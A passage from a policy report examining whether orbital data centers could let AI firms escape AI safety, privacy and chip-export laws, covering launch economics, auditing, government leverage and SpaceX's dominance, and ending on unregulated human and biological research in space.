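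An American company that wanted a certificate would describe its spacecraft and planned operations, and attest that the craft was not a weapon and carried no weapons of mass destruction. The Office of Space Commerce would send the application to the State Department, the military, NASA and other agencies. The company would normally get an answer within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. Approval would be the default. The office could refuse only if:

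- the company was unlikely to keep its commitments
- the mission threatened national security
- the mission threatened American treaty obligations or foreign relations
- the mission posed unacceptable dangers to public safety or to other operations in space

An agency that wanted to block a mission or impose conditions on it would have to identify a specific and compelling risk and show that the government could not deal with it in a less restrictive way.

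The safety and security grounds are broad enough to cover a dangerous AI model or a laboratory working with a deadly virus. However, the reviewers might never learn of either, because the proposed application would not specifically ask which models a computer will run or which organisms a laboratory will hold. After approval, supervision could consist of periodic attestations and limited reporting. A company would have to report material changes, such as a new owner or a different mission design, but it is unclear whether loading a new model would count.

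A larger weakness is that a company expecting a refusal need not apply and can use the existing launch and radio licenses instead. The proposal provides only that the department may try to stay informed about such missions. Certification could become partly enforceable if other agencies relied on it. The FCC, for example, might waive its debris rules for companies that obtain a certificate and comply with it. It could then act against a company that broke its commitments, but only if the company had chosen to take part.

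Critics who favor light regulation have attacked the plan's legal basis. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's response to the December draft, Dunstan (2026) welcomed the general approach but argued that Congress had never given the department authority over space activities beyond licensing satellites that observe Earth. He wrote that an executive order can't create that authority, so Congress must act first. Adams and Reese's *Cleared for Launch*, a law firm's commentary, says the process also appears to bypass the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

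The department replies that its existing duty to promote the space industry is enough for a voluntary program. It may not be enough for a mandatory one. Morgan Lewis reports that Taylor Jordan, the office's director, acknowledged at the July hearing that fully closing the gap may require powers the office does not have. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, would not commit to legislation. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed to find a solution.

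The department has gone ahead without a new law. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* reports that in November 2026 the office selected four companies for a pilot and published a first application form for comment. The office's *SCC "Frequently Asked Questions"* says a completed certificate would probably include "recommended best practices" for the mission.

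## Which AI rules reach a computer in orbit

Neither Article VI nor the new American certificate makes a satellite operator disclose which AI models its computers run. Rules about the models must come from laws that govern AI, chips and data on the ground. Each of those laws applies because of a particular fact, such as who trained a model or where its users live. A firm that moves its computers to orbit escapes only the laws that depend on where the computers are.

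Six bodies of law matter most. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. The European Union has the AI Act and a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States also restricts exports of the advanced chips that AI runs on.

| Law | What makes it apply | Does the computer's location matter? |
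|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Who trained the model and with how much computing power; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Only as one possible link |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, with a link to Illinois needed for registration | Only for registration |
| EU AI Act | Putting a model or system on the EU market, or use of a system's output there | No |
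| GDPR | A business presence, customers or monitored people in the EU | Rarely |
| US chip export rules | Sending chips abroad; in some cases, where a data center's customers have their headquarters | Yes |

### State laws about developers

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The single H100 chip on Starcloud's satellite would need about 3,000 years to reach that threshold at its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the training between orbit and the ground.

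All such developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a short report when they release a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months or so, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. None of these duties depends on where the computers are.

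New York copied much of this, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A satellite passing over Buffalo is not operating in New York, because no state's territory extends into orbit. For the same reason, passing over China or Russia does not subject a satellite to their laws, contrary to National Law Review's suggestion that it could. But a model that runs in orbit and serves a bank in Manhattan is deployed in New York.

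The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses similar geographic wording only for the duty to register with the state and pay a fee. Its other duties have no such limit, but that does not make them apply worldwide. Courts in California and Illinois ordinarily presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, and the US Constitution requires some connection between a state and a company it regulates.

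The company that owns the satellites may have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts models that others developed is not a frontier developer in New York. If SpaceX rented computers in orbit to an AI company, the AI company would have to file the reports, just as it would if the computers were in Ohio.

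A large developer would also gain little by escaping these laws. They mainly require disclosure, and none forbids a company from training a model. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so building satellites to avoid the fine would make no sense.

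### The EU's AI Act and privacy law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system whose output people use inside it. An American firm that answers a German customer's questions from orbit is in the same position as one that answers them from Virginia. However, the Act largely exempts research and development on a model before its release, so a foreign firm that never offers its model or the output in Europe has few duties under the Act, whether its computers are on the ground or in space.

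Article 3 of the GDPR works in a similar way. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, identifies four separate grounds on which the regulation could cover a data center in space:

- The company processes data in connection with a stable business presence in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere.
- It deliberately offers goods or services to people in the EU, for instance by taking payment in euros.
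- It monitors the behavior of people in the EU.
- International law makes a member state's law apply at the place of processing, as it does in an embassy.

Only the last ground depends on the satellite itself. European data regulators have applied it to ships that fly a member state's flag, and Giannoni-Crystal argues that it would also cover a satellite on a member state's register. A company with no European customers could therefore become subject to the GDPR by registering its satellite in France. American laws on data breaches mostly depend on where the victims live, so a New Yorker should have the same right to a warning whether their data leaks from orbit or from New Jersey.

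Enforcing these rules is harder. A 2024 report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, called enforcement against companies with no property in the EU "very difficult, if not impossible". In 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek to suspend its service there. The app disappeared from app stores, but DeepSeek ignored the order without moving to orbit, and Italians could still use its website. Giannoni-Crystal expects enforcement against orbital data centers to remain possible for now, because their operators will still have ties to the ground.

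### Chips that leave Earth without being exported

Export law, by contrast, depends on where the hardware goes. The United States requires a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides the applications. It reviews sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case.

Sending a chip to orbit, however, is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, last updated in January 2025, lists launching a spacecraft or payload first. eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* contains the same exclusion for military technology. Congress put a similar provision in commercial launch law, as Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) explains, so the Bureau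 probably could not remove the exclusion alone.

A company can therefore launch a satellite full of AI chips from Florida without an export license for the launch. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* (2016), transferring ownership, control or registration of a spacecraft to a buyer from an arms-embargoed country, such as China, counts as an export. A transfer to a buyer from most other countries does not, unless the spacecraft is of a kind that services or assembles other spacecraft.

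The government has applied stricter export rules at sea. Since October 2024, it has counted a shipment to a launch platform in international waters as an export to the country that owns or controls the platform, according to *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (2024), also from Wiley. Under a similar rule for satellites, sending chips to a Jamaican satellite would count as an export to Jamaica.

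In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the chip rules to cover computers that customers use remotely. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) says the aim was to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

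The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Data centers that share work over digital links count together, so a group of laser-linked satellites would probably count as one data center.

A rule based on the customer's headquarters may not cover a satellite built in the United States and launched from Florida, even though such a rule seems well suited to orbit, where a satellite's location means little. The seller needs a license only for an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country, and the launch may involve none of these. The rule also covers later transfers that put chips to a forbidden use, but it is unclear whether renting out a satellite already in orbit would be a transfer within any country.

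The Bureau of Industry and Security can also put pressure on lenient states. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. A small country with a satellite registry would have to weigh the fees it earns from registering satellites against its own supply of computing power.

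The November rule also removed a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The control was part of a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced. A company that trains a model in California and sends it to a satellite or a foreign subsidiary no longer has to worry about that control.

### Three invented firms

Suppose Dalby, a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue, trains a frontier model and sells access to it in New York, Chicago and Berlin. It then moves the computing from Texas to satellites that it launches from Florida and registers in the United States. Dalby no longer needs a Texas building permit, but every AI and privacy law that applied before still applies. The move does not change its position under the chip rules either, since its chips are not exports in either place.

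Dalby then sets up a subsidiary, Dalby Overseas, in a country with no AI law. The subsidiary buys new satellites, launches them from Florida, registers them in its own country and trains the next model aboard. SB 53 still covers the American parent if it ordered the training, even though the subsidiary carries it out, because the law also applies to whoever "initiated the training". New York and Illinois define a developer broadly enough to include a group of companies acting together. All three states add up the revenue of affiliated companies, so Dalby Overseas would count as a large developer even if it had no sales. The European laws apply as before because the customers are still in Berlin.

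Under the chip rules, Dalby Overseas could gain something by putting its chips in orbit if it wanted Chinese customers. If it put 1,000 H100 chips in a data center on the ground in its own country and rented them all to a company in Beijing, its supplier would need an export license. Launching the same chips from Florida might not require an export license, but the launch authorities could object on national security grounds, and the US government could put pressure on the parent company. The subsidiary would gain much less if it had only Western customers. For example, the November rule added license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted qualifying companies with American parents if the seller files reports.

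Tolman is a third company, based in the same lenient country, with no American or European owners, staff or customers. It launches on another country's rocket and uses its model only for its own research. New York's law does not apply because the model has no link to New York. California and Illinois have no practical way to enforce their laws against Tolman. The AI Act does not apply because Tolman offers nothing in the EU and nobody there uses the output. The GDPR does not apply unless Tolman monitors people in Europe.

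American chip rules could still affect Tolman before launch. They cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so Tolman's supplier might need a license to ship chips to the satellite factory or the launch site, depending on the country.

| Law | Dalby | Dalby Overseas | Tolman | Same result for a ground data center in the lenient country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Applies | Applies | No practical hold | Yes |
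| RAISE Act | Applies | Applies | Does not apply | Yes |
| SB 315 | Applies | Applies | No practical hold | Yes |
| AI Act | Applies | Applies | Does not apply | Yes |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies | Does not apply unless it monitors people in the EU | Yes |
| Chip rules | No license for the launch | No license for the launch | May restrict supply before launch | No, because sending chips there is an export |

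Tolman escapes the AI laws because it has no connection with the places that passed them, and it could do the same from the ground. It also has to keep its model to itself, because local laws would apply if it sold access in New York or Berlin. Tolman therefore gets little of the profit abroad that would make a haven worthwhile.

Secrecy alone would help Dalby less. If it used its model only internally, it would no longer have to publish a report on the model's release, but it would still have to give the American states its safety framework, incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

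### What an auditor needs to see

A law that applies to Dalby is of little use if nobody can tell whether Dalby obeys it. However, the audits that AI laws now require do not support National Law Review's warning that being in orbit prevents effective auditing.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's main section, including its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may ban copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises,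 but those premises can be an office in San Francisco, and the auditor does not need physical access to the company's computers.

The AI Act lets the European Commission go further without visiting a data center. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model through a remote connection, and ask for source code. A test of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent works the same way whether the chips are on the ground or in orbit.

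Incident reports depend on what the company's staff notice and are willing to disclose. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, and all three states require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. National Law Review raises the concern that a satellite might be out of contact for the whole 72 hours that the GDPR allows for reporting a data breach. This is unlikely for a commercial data center, which can't serve customers while it is out of contact, and the 72 hours start only when the company learns of the breach. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers or violations, and those employees work on Earth.

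Physical access matters more when officials do not trust the documents. An operator could, for example, use its satellites for an undeclared training run. On the ground, a court could send experts to copy the disks or attach monitoring equipment. In orbit, the closest substitute is remote attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic proof of the software it is running.

Some existing rights would also be less useful in orbit. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act may apply to orbital data centers on which European banks depend. The act requires contracts for critical services to give banks and their supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, but nobody could inspect a satellite on site.

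Officials would find it harder to check how much computing a developer had used in orbit than on the ground, where it is already difficult. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Officials can compare a company's figures with its chip purchases and, for a data center on the ground, its electricity bill. A satellite has no electricity bill, but it can't use more power than its solar panels supply, and a large constellation is hard to hide. Outsiders could therefore estimate the most computing the satellites could have done, but they couldn't tell what it was for.

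Chips in orbit are harder to smuggle than chips on land. American officials visit foreign buyers to check that exported goods are still where they should be, because smugglers can resell a chip from a warehouse in Malaysia to a buyer in China. Officials can't visit a satellite, but nobody can remove its chips and resell them either. A prohibited customer could still use the chips remotely. To detect that, officials need the operator's customer records and evidence of who owns each customer, as they would for a data center on land.

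All of this works reasonably well for Dalby, which has offices to visit, employees who might talk and a business to lose if it lies. Tolman files no reports and hires no auditor, so an inspection might be the only way to learn what it is doing. Foreign officials would need the lenient country's permission to enter a data center on its territory, and they probably wouldn't get it. Moving the data center to orbit therefore mainly takes away that country's own power to send in the police.

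## What orbital computing costs and what it still needs from Earth

A data center in a lenient country escapes most of the same AI laws as one in orbit and currently costs far less. The one in orbit is also out of reach of the police, but the number of firms that would pay extra for that depends mainly on the launch price per kilogram.

### The price of escape

In its May 2026 report, Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing on the ground and in orbit over five years. The chips cost $25.6 billion in every case. The differences come from electricity, buildings, cooling and staff on the ground, and from solar panels, radiators, spacecraft and launches in orbit. Forethought spread the construction costs of a ground data center over 20 years but wrote off each satellite after five.

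By this estimate, a data center costs $37.6 billion if it draws power from the electricity grid, $36.8 billion if it makes its own from solar panels and gas turbines, and $42.5 billion if it relies on solar panels and batteries. If freedom from regulation were orbit's only advantage, a firm would be paying the difference between these figures and the cost in orbit to get it.

| Launch cost per kg | Cost in orbit | Compared with the grid | Compared with solar and gas on site |
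|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $48.2 billion | $10.6 billion more | $11.4 billion more |
| $100 | $35.0 billion | $2.6 billion less | $1.8 billion less |
| $50 | $30.3 billion | $7.3 billion less | $6.5 billion less |

At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs 28 percent more than using the grid, or about $2.1 billion more a year. No firm would pay that to avoid the fines in the state AI laws, but one might pay it to escape an outright ban. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size could afford the extra cost if the banned work were valuable enough.

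A straight line between the first two rows puts the break-even point with the grid at a launch cost of about $130 per kilogram. This is a rough estimate because Forethought also assumed that engineers would make the hardware lighter as launch costs fell, by 17 percent compared with hardware on the ground at $100 per kilogram and by 54 percent at $50.

Below the break-even point, a firm would move to orbit to save money and get any legal advantage as a by-product. Companies with no interest in escaping oversight would move too. A government that wanted to keep computing on the ground would then be asking its own companies to pay more than their foreign competitors.

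Launch prices are still far above that point. Forethought puts the current cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, and its estimates of launches and capacity imply that a gigawatt of orbital computing would weigh about 40,000 tonnes. Launching it today would cost about $60 billion, more than a ground data center including its chips. A firm that wanted only 10 megawatts would pay about $600 million for the launches.

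### Stricter tests of the same idea

Forethought's break-even point depends partly on radiators. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite must radiate it from large panels. Forethought assumed panels that shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, and no one has flown such panels at the necessary scale. If engineers could not improve on the station's design, the cost at $100 per kilogram would rise by $3.5 billion, to $38.5 billion, and a small escape premium would return, though orbit would still be cheaper at $50 per kilogram.

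In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sets a harder test, based on the cost of a ground data center without its chips, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If the equivalent orbital equipment weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an operator can spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the spacecraft before orbit becomes more expensive. The public price of launch alone on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket today, is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount.

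The two studies are compatible if satellites become very cheap to build. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, Turyshev's test leaves $150 to $900 per kilogram for the spacecraft, its ground links and its operation. By Forethought's figures, Starlink-style solar panels cost about $70 per kilogram, which is plausible for a company that mass-produces them. A small firm ordering a few satellites would probably pay much more.

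Turyshev also calculates that computing delivered over five years costs 27 percent more if a tenth of the satellites fail each year, and 58 percent more if a fifth do. Forethought had already added 38 percent to the cost of launch and other non-chip hardware to allow for dead chips, so adding Turyshev's increase to its totals would count some failures twice.

Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven, gives a lower estimate in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion. This estimate relies on Musk's claim of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. Using Turyshev's weight estimate, it would cost $8 billion at the same price per kilogram.

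Turyshev expects orbital computing to make sense first for data already in space, such as satellite images, and for processing aboard communications networks. General computing for people on Earth has to meet the strictest cost test because it competes with ground data centers. A regulatory haven would need this kind of computing because its profits come from customers on Earth.

### Where Starship stands

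All the favorable estimates depend on Starship, the large SpaceX rocket that is meant to be fully reusable. Its first stage, the booster, lifts the upper stage most of the way out of the atmosphere and then returns. The upper stage carries the satellites to orbit. Forethought estimated what a flight would cost SpaceX if each new rocket cost $90 million to build:

| Use of the rocket | Cost per flight | Cost per kg |
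|---|---|---|
| New rocket every time | $95 million | about $475 |
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | $41 million | about $228 |
| Both stages fly 10 times | $14 million | about $93 |
| Both stages fly 25 times | $7.6 million | about $51 |

The figures assume full loads of 150 to 200 tonnes, and they are SpaceX's costs, not its prices. Without a competitor, SpaceX could charge other companies well above cost, so the escape premium might vanish for SpaceX years before it did for anyone else.

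Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight. One engine on each stage shut down early, and the mission was shorter than planned (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). During the next flight, on November 14, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning upper stage for the first time (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico. It had caught boosters on three earlier flights, most recently the eighth (Smith, 2026, *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*).

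Each of these two flights released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Van Berkel gives their weight as two tonnes each, or about 52 tonnes per flight. Launching so small a load on a new $95 million rocket costs about $1,800 per kilogram, though a test flight is not meant to be economical.

SpaceX has not yet flown the same upper stage twice. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Starship's 16th flight will use two new vehicles. Cutting launch costs to $100 per kilogram would require flying each stage about ten times, with little heat shield repair between flights.

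Forethought described a fast and a slow path for orbital computing. On the fast path, Starship starts deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, which it has now done, and SpaceX can reuse Starship rapidly by 2027. Up to 100 gigawatts of computing could then be in orbit by the end of 2030. On the slow path, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in mid-2030 and launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031.

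Musk says that data centers with Nvidia chips will reach orbit in 2027, but the earliest date in SpaceX's share offering filing is a year later (Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*). In the same filing, quoted by van Berkel, SpaceX warns that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Launch permits could also slow the growth of orbital computing. The FAA's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought calculates that the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital computing to become a substantial share of the total. The news site SpacePolicyOnline listed FAA meetings on November 17 about allowing more launches from Texas. A company that goes to orbit to avoid dozens of local planning boards therefore depends on one federal agency that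 can hold up its whole business.

### Running models and training them

Orbit suits some AI work, such as answering customers' questions, much better than other work. A model can answer a question on a handful of chips that need not communicate with chips elsewhere. A large Starlink satellite has roughly enough power for one modern rack of AI chips. Van Berkel expects that a single satellite will soon be able to run a leading model, so an operator could add capacity one satellite at a time. A signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach low orbit, and if one satellite fails, the others keep working.

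Training a leading model takes thousands of racks working together. In the usual method, each rack holds a copy of the model, processes a different slice of the training data, and calculates how the model should change. All the racks then average their results before any can start the next step. Ground data centers exchange these results over dense networks of cables, but satellites have to use lasers.

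Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart, each connected to its neighbors by lasers as fast as Starlink's. For each network, he calculated how much data one half could exchange with the other.

| Network | Data exchanged between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Ground data center | 28,800 terabytes a second |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes a second |
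| Satellites in a flat sheet | 2.25 terabytes a second |

The chips in orbit would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Van Berkel's rough estimate is that training there would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground. He considers it "not credible" that leading models could be trained cost-effectively in orbit within two or three years, and thinks even ten years would be optimistic.

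Better lasers could change this. Google hopes to connect satellites in a tight formation with links about 100 times as fast as Starlink's. Starcloud has proposed avoiding lasers by docking computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, but nobody has built anything like that in space. Larger satellites would not help by themselves, because a constellation would need fewer of them and so would have fewer links between its two halves.

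Dead chips are a further problem. During 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 hardware failures, about one every three hours. Technicians replaced the faulty parts, and the run resumed from its last saved state. In orbit, the software would have to work around every dead chip. Radiation can also flip bits in memory. These errors hardly matter when a trained model is in use, since the operator can reload it, but an undetected error might spread through a training run. Forethought expects error correction to deal with such errors.

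These limits apply to the largest models, but the law may apply to smaller ones. By van Berkel's figures, a modern rack performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A satellite carrying one rack would need more than six years at full speed to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which is longer than it is likely to last. But the 81-satellite cluster in Google's research design could reach the threshold in about four months if its links kept the chips busy a quarter of the time. A company could therefore use orbital computers to train a model large enough to regulate long before it could use them to train one of the best.

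For the next several years, then, a firm that wants a leading model in orbit will have to train it on the ground and send it up. Officials in the country where the firm trains the model will be able to enter the building, but once the model is in orbit, they will have much more trouble finding out how the firm has altered it and who is using it.

### What a government could cut off

A finished satellite makes its own electricity, but its operator still needs things from Earth that some government can withhold.

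| Need | Who could withhold it | When the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers and the governments that control exports | When it builds its next satellites |
| Launches | The launch company and the launching country | When it has satellites ready to launch |
| Radio spectrum | National regulators such as the FCC | When a regulator refuses or revokes a license |
| Ground stations | The country where each station stands | Almost at once |
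| Staff | The countries where they live and work | Within days or weeks |
| Payment | Banks and the governments of customers' countries | Within days or weeks |

**Ground stations** offer the most direct way to interrupt a service. Forethought calls the ground network the weak link in an orbital data center's security. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking Viasat's ground network without touching its satellites. A government with legal authority over a station could order its operator to stop carrying the traffic.

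One country can't always cut off a satellite constellation by itself. Laser links can pass data to a satellite above another country and down to a station there, so governments would have to cooperate, or the operator's home government would have to act. A government can use jamming to make a satellite service unreliable over its own territory, but the satellites keep working for everyone else. In 2026, Iran disrupted Starlink so badly that more than 80 percent of data packets were lost. SpaceX cut the loss to around 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored the service.

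Closing ground stations also hurts some businesses more than others. A company that answers customers' questions needs a connection all day, but one that trained a dangerous model in orbit might need to send down only one file. Closing the stations after that would achieve nothing.

Governments can still reach a firm's **staff and payments** wherever its satellites are. Controllers on the ground have to update software, respond to faults and plan replacements. A business that takes payments also usually needs a company in an ordinary country, as HavenCo's clients found.

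An operator needs **chips and launches** to build a constellation and to replace it when it wears out. Forethought thinks that by the time Starship is ready, chip production may limit orbital computing more than launches do, so an operator in orbit would compete with every ground data center for the same chips. A government that controlled the chip supply could stop a constellation from growing without revoking any license.

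### A constellation without resupply

A government that cut off chips and launches would have to wait for the chips already in orbit to fail. Forethought assumed that 9 percent of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience on the ground. At that rate, the share still working after *n* years is 0.91ⁿ, or 62 percent after five years. Nobody knows the true rate in orbit, so the table also gives the result for a much higher one.

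| Years without resupply | Chips working at 9% loss a year | Chips working at 20% loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 51% |
| 4 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 62% | 33% |

The decline would probably steepen after that. Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years, and Forethought expects cheap solar cells to lose about 8 percent of their power a year. A satellite without working thrusters can't hold its orbit or avoid collisions, even if its chips still run.

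The chips would also become outdated. Turyshev gives an example in which hardware loses competitiveness at a rate of 20 percent a year as newer chips come out. Combined with a 9 percent yearly loss, this would reduce the constellation's computing power, relative to what competitors on the ground could then buy, to less than a quarter of its original level after five years.

To avoid this, an operator with a gigawatt in orbit would have to replace about a fifth of its satellites every year. At 40,000 tonnes per gigawatt, that means launching 8,000 tonnes a year, or about 53 full Starship loads.

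Cutting off resupply works slowly, however. An operator that defied an order today would still have 91 percent of its chips working a year from now, and a year is plenty of time to run a fraudulent service or finish a forbidden project. Losing resupply would do little to stop a company that needed only a few months, though it would threaten one that hoped to stay in business for decades.

### Fragile satellites and durable constellations

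Forethought regards satellites as easy targets because they follow predictable paths, anyone with suitable equipment can track them, and their operators can't put them behind walls. A reckless state with few satellites of its own could threaten everyone else's by scattering debris through a busy range of altitudes. A nuclear explosion in orbit would be worse, damaging satellites regardless of which country owned them and clearly breaching the Outer Space Treaty.

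The opposite view is that an attacker would have to destroy many satellites to reduce computing capacity significantly. Turyshev calculates that a gigawatt spread over 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each loses only 0.01 percent of its capacity when one fails. With 100 large platforms instead, each loss would remove 1 percent. Ordinary debris has done little harm so far. Forethought found no confirmed Starlink failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation.

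Both views can be right, because they describe different designs. Widely spaced small satellites suit running models and should survive scattered losses well. Training calls for satellites a few hundred meters apart or for docked modules, which would be easier to destroy. Van Berkel warns that debris from one damaged satellite in a tight formation could set off failures among its neighbors.

Spreading computers over thousands of satellites does not protect them from a shared fault. Turyshev points out that one event, such as a bad software update, can disable many satellites at once. The people who send those updates work on the ground, which is another reason a government that could reach them would have little cause to attack the hardware.

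The United States has refrained from destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles since 2022 and encourages other countries to do the same. It is very unlikely to break that policy just to enforce a reporting rule, so satellites' fragility gives regulators very little leverage.

### One launch company with an AI business

Forethought expects that for several years only SpaceX will be able to launch orbital data centers cheaply and in large numbers. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, compared with at least 150 for Starship, and Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. China does not expect to fly its comparable rocket, Long March 9, before 2030.

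SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so it would be launching data centers for its own competitors. So far, it has been willing to sell to rivals. The December launch schedule in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) includes satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with SpaceX's Starlink in satellite internet. In AI, Gerut lists computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google among SpaceX's sources of revenue.

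SpaceX might be less willing to sell launches to competitors once launch capacity was scarce. Forethought sees a strategic reason for SpaceX to build orbital data centers even at an initial loss, because it could secure the market and the best orbits before anyone else had a similar rocket. A competing AI company would then have to buy launches at SpaceX's price or rent computing from it.

This concentration is useful at first to a government worried about havens. A company that registered its satellites in a lenient country would still need a rocket, and while Starship had no rival, the only cheap one would belong to an American company that needs American licenses to fly. Washington could require SpaceX to find out what a customer's computers were for before launching them. However, SpaceX would then be checking its competitors' plans, and it would have a commercial interest in turning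 them down.

Disciplining SpaceX itself would be harder. The government can easily act against its executives and licenses, but it also relies on SpaceX to launch its spy satellites. 林 lists three missions for the National Reconnaissance Office and one for the Space Force in December. Grounding the company's rockets over a breach of AI rules would delay government satellites, so officials would probably seek a narrower penalty, such as a fine or a condition on the data center license.

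Washington and SpaceX therefore have most of the leverage over everyone else, and each has strong leverage over the other. The company most likely to escape close oversight in orbit during the next several years is an American one that the US government can't easily do without. Small states with lenient registries would become more important if another country developed a cheap heavy rocket and was willing to launch satellites that the United States had refused.

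## Risky biology in space, as escape from rules and as containment

Some ethicists expect private space stations to attract biological and medical experiments that governments restrict on Earth. A few scientists see the isolation of space as a reason to keep the most hazardous samples there, where a leak could not easily reach anyone on the ground.

### Human research without public money

In *Ethically cleared to launch?*, published in *Science* in September 2023, Rahimzadeh, Fogarty and colleagues warned that American law requires an independent ethics review of research on people when the federal government funds it, but not when private organizations pay for everything. The group of 25 specialists in medicine, ethics and space law included employees of NASA, the FAA and the companies Axiom Space and Blue Origin. They asked companies to seek review anyway, and to weigh the added risk of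 each experiment against the already high risk of spaceflight.

Dorit Donoviel, a space medicine researcher in the group, was blunter with the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan for his early 2024 story in *Aerospace America*. Without public funds, she said, "you can pretty much do what you want to humans". Governments led or sponsored only five of the 12 missions that carried people to space in 2023. Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer who also signed the group's article, imagined a company offering a half-price ticket to anyone who agreed to a test on their brainwaves. In exchange for a trip to space, people may accept risks they would refuse in an ordinary clinic.

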